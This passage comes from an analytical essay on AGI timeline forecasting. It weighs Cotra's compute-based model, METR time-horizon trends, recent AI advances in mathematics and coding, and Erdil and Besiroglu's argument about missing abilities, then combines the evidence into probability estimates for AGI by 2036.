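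Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative system, because researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built, as they can for a narrow test. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching the 2012 system was easy by the standards of frontier AI.

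With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043. Cotra's median requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP gives a similar date. It is 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute, and effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would cover that in about eleven years, by 2031. But the 10.7-fold figure assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, which is disputed. With Gundlach's 1.6-fold rate, effective compute grows 5.8-fold a year and reaches the requirement around 2035. A slowdown in chips would delay both dates.

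Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement was very broad, but she treated growth in compute and algorithms as known, so the distribution did not allow for errors in those growth rates. Barnett and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, both criticised the model as overconfident for this reason. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

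It is too early to say that her distribution for the compute requirement was right, because the true requirement will remain unknown until somebody builds AGI, and perhaps afterwards. Alexander thinks the distribution fits how far AI seems to have come and how far it still has to go, but that is an impression. He also judges her by the date of AGI, although she was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined as AI that could raise world economic growth to 20% or 30% a year. One reader who insists on this definition still considers a median of around 2050 reasonable.

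A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected instead that social pressure might have shaped the final date. If so, a better figure for algorithms would only have led Cotra to adjust something else. Alexander doubted this because the image-recognition study was the only suitable one he knew of from that time. The commenter pointed out that in 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 by changing about five other things, so she had plenty of room for judgement. Cotra had said that these changes came mostly from further thought and discussion, not from events. Outsiders can't settle whether social pressure affected the date, but any choice of range or ceiling leaves the same room for judgement.

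### Whether AGI looks close

An even spread is only a starting point, and Shulman never used it alone. In 2005 he saw nothing that looked close to AGI. Halving the weight on the next two orders of magnitude for that reason would have lowered the chance of AGI in the following decade from 6% to 3%. He told Patel that in the 2000s he expected AGI by about the middle of the century. He thought that if researchers failed to find the right algorithms on their own, they could eventually learn them from the brain.

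Applying the same test in late 2026 leads to a different answer. One of the most useful measures comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI agents over a hundred software tasks and records how long human experts need for each. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-2's horizon was a few seconds and GPT-4's was a few minutes. Todd reports for 80,000 Hours that by September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours and METR could not make harder tasks fast enough. The horizon doubled about every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since.

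METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that estimates of frontier models' 50% time horizons may be about 30% too high, and possibly as much as 60%. At the current pace, though, an error of 30% amounts to only two months of progress. The choice of tasks doesn't seem to matter much either. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and the results mostly fell within the earlier margins of error.

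Reliability makes a much larger difference. If a model has to succeed 80% of the time, its horizon falls from over 16 hours to about three. From there, doubling every four months would bring the horizon to a month of full-time work in about two years and a year of work in about three. If doubling slowed to every seven months, the horizon would reach a month in early 2030 and a year in 2032. Both dates are well before the end of 2036, but extrapolating that far assumes that longer tasks aren't harder in some new way.

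AI has improved at mathematics even faster than optimistic forecasters expected. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached the top of the scale by September 2026. In October AI solved hundreds of important open problems, many of which mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. AI has also solved one of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In the process, OpenAI's models produced over 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text, which Todd compares to more than a thousand years of human thought.

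Carlsmith cited mathematics as a reason for caution in his exchange with Kokotajlo. DeepMind had found that making its language model Gopher larger helped less with mathematics and logical reasoning than with other subjects, and its researchers doubted that scale alone would bring a breakthrough. They may have been right, since the breakthrough came after developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But a forecaster who concluded that AI would stay weak at mathematics for a long time would have been wrong.

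AI has also begun to do part of the work of AI research. OpenAI says its strongest internal model can do the work of a human intern. In surveys seven months apart, Anthropic's employees first estimated that AI sped up coding by a factor of 1.25, then by a factor of 4. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has multiplied coders' productivity at AI companies by a factor closer to 2. Either figure would have seemed remarkable in 2020, but coding is only part of research, and the slower parts limit the overall gain, as in Benson-Tilsen's example.

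### Long and messy work

Models are still much worse at long projects that lack a clear measure of success. Most office jobs involve deciding what to do, working with many other people and remembering months of background. Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to teach these skills, because nobody can quickly check whether the work was good. Models also need far more examples than people do, and they don't keep learning on the job as employees do. Todd considers this the best case against AGI by 2030, because it means AI could surpass everyone at mathematics and coding and still remain a tool.

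According to Todd, METR found similar rates of improvement on the messier tasks in its collection and in other fields it examined. The comparison with other fields is less certain because METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used weaker data for many of them. If models start far enough behind in messy work, they may also fall short for years even while improving at a similar rate.

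AI hasn't yet replaced most office workers, but that is only weak evidence that AGI is far away. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time. Raising its accuracy on each step to 99% raises that to 82%. Shulman compared partial automation to a self-driving car with ten times the human accident rate, which would cost so much to insure that hardly anyone would use it. Where mistakes add up or are expensive, AI's economic effects can stay small until shortly before it becomes reliable enough, so a forecaster would see similar effects whether AGI was three years away or fifteen.

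### Counting the missing abilities

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked on forecasting at Epoch AI, gave Patel a less optimistic reading of the same history in April 2025. Besiroglu observed that the compute used to train AI had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude in about ten years, and that AI had gained about one major ability for every three orders of magnitude. It had learned to play complex games, then to use language, and then to reason abstractly, write code and perhaps do mathematics.

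Besiroglu thought AI might still lack several more capabilities, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as fully as people do. He expected compute to grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. Erdil guessed that AI able to do every remote job would arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu guessed somewhat earlier.

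The forecast depends heavily on how many abilities are missing, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each missing ability requires three more orders of magnitude of compute, and that compute grows by another 3.5 orders of magnitude by 2031, then by 0.18 a year. If one ability is missing, AI acquires it by about 2030. If two are missing, the second arrives around 2045, which happens to match Erdil's date. If three are missing, the last arrives in the early 2060s. Erdil and Besiroglu did not present this calculation, and nobody knows how many abilities remain or whether they all require the same amount of compute. A forecaster who considers one, two, three and four equally likely spreads probability almost evenly over the next twelve orders of magnitude. Counting abilities therefore leads back to something close to the even spread, but with a lower upper limit than the one based on evolution.

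Patel objected that the remaining steps might be easy, since developers had turned language models into reasoning models with little extra compute. Besiroglu answered that this looked easy only in retrospect. In 2015, researchers would first have needed enormous amounts of text, far larger computers and many other inventions. Erdil added that AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go, had also looked like the core of a general intelligence, but the same approach didn't work very well when researchers tried it on mathematics and other subjects.

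Events since then have partly contradicted them. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude spent 48 hours stuck in one cave in a Pokémon game, although it could explain how to get out. Anthropic's Fable 5 has now finished a Pokémon game in 50 hours using only the images on the screen, which is about as fast as a person. Agents have gone from struggling to book a flight to completing software tasks that take an expert two working days. The largest known training run is still the one for Grok 4, which came out three months after the conversation, so going by known runs, this progress has taken far less than three orders of magnitude more training compute.

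Their reading still has some support. Developers used only a tiny fraction of their training compute for reinforcement learning in 2024, but most of it by 2026. They can't repeat that shift, so compute for reinforcement learning can now grow only as fast as training compute as a whole. But the fast growth in compute has not ended yet. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 0.52 orders of magnitude a year.

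Besiroglu also named two things that would change his mind. One was an AI that could finish a game newly released on Steam, with no guides or earlier versions to learn from. Pokémon doesn't qualify, because there is so much advice about it online. The other was OpenAI reaching revenue of about $500 billion a year. All frontier AI companies together earn about $100 billion a year, though their growth sped up from 4.7-fold in 2025 to an annual rate of 5.5-fold in 2026, as of the end of September. Even at threefold growth, their combined revenue would pass $500 billion in about a year and a half.

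In 2023, Erdil expected AI to take about 40 years to automate every job that people can do remotely. He later shortened this to 30 years, and then gave Patel a date of 2045. In 2026, he said that progress had been faster than in about three-quarters of the futures he had imagined in late 2023.

### How far the evidence should move a forecast

A forecaster can combine this evidence with the even spread by estimating how many times more likely the evidence would be if the requirement were within reach by 2036 than if it were further away, then multiplying the original odds by that factor. With 14 orders of magnitude left, the original odds of reaching the requirement by 2036 are 5 to 9 if compute gains five orders by then, and 2.4 to 11.6 if growth slows sharply after 2028.

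| How many times as likely the evidence is if AGI is within reach | Chance of AGI by 2036, five orders gained | Chance of AGI by 2036, 2.4 orders gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 9% |
| 1 | 36% | 17% |
| 2 | 53% | 29% |
| 4 | 69% | 45% |
| 10 | 85% | 67% |

Shulman's adjustment for 2005 corresponds to a factor below 1. Such a factor is hard to defend now that AI is solving famous open problems and speeding up its developers' work. A factor of 10 is also hard to defend, because AI could have reached its present level even if long, messy work needed many more orders of magnitude of compute, and AlphaZero shows how misleading an impressive system can be. Factors between 2 and 4 seem more reasonable, but people who agree on all the evidence could still choose different ones.

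Reaching Todd's 70% probability of transformative effects before 2036 would require a factor of about 4 if compute grows by five orders of magnitude, and about 11 if it grows by 2.4. The factor would have to be larger if the range of possible compute requirements were wider, but it could be smaller if the forecaster also counted algorithmic gains.

In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reached a similar number more simply. He expects AGI within five to ten years if current trends continue. Someone who thinks progress is equally likely to be slower than the trend, about on trend or faster should therefore give AGI a two-thirds chance of arriving in that time. This again applies the principle of indifference, here to three outcomes that he chose himself. One commenter objected that Alexander had left out the possibility that the whole approach fails or that investors stop paying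 for it, which could add decades. Alexander thought a collapse in investment would probably delay progress by only a year or two, since Google and other rich companies could buy the failed firms' data centres cheaply and carry on. Another reader replied that investors might also stop paying for new chip factories, in which case the supply of compute would stop accelerating even if the existing data centres stayed in use.
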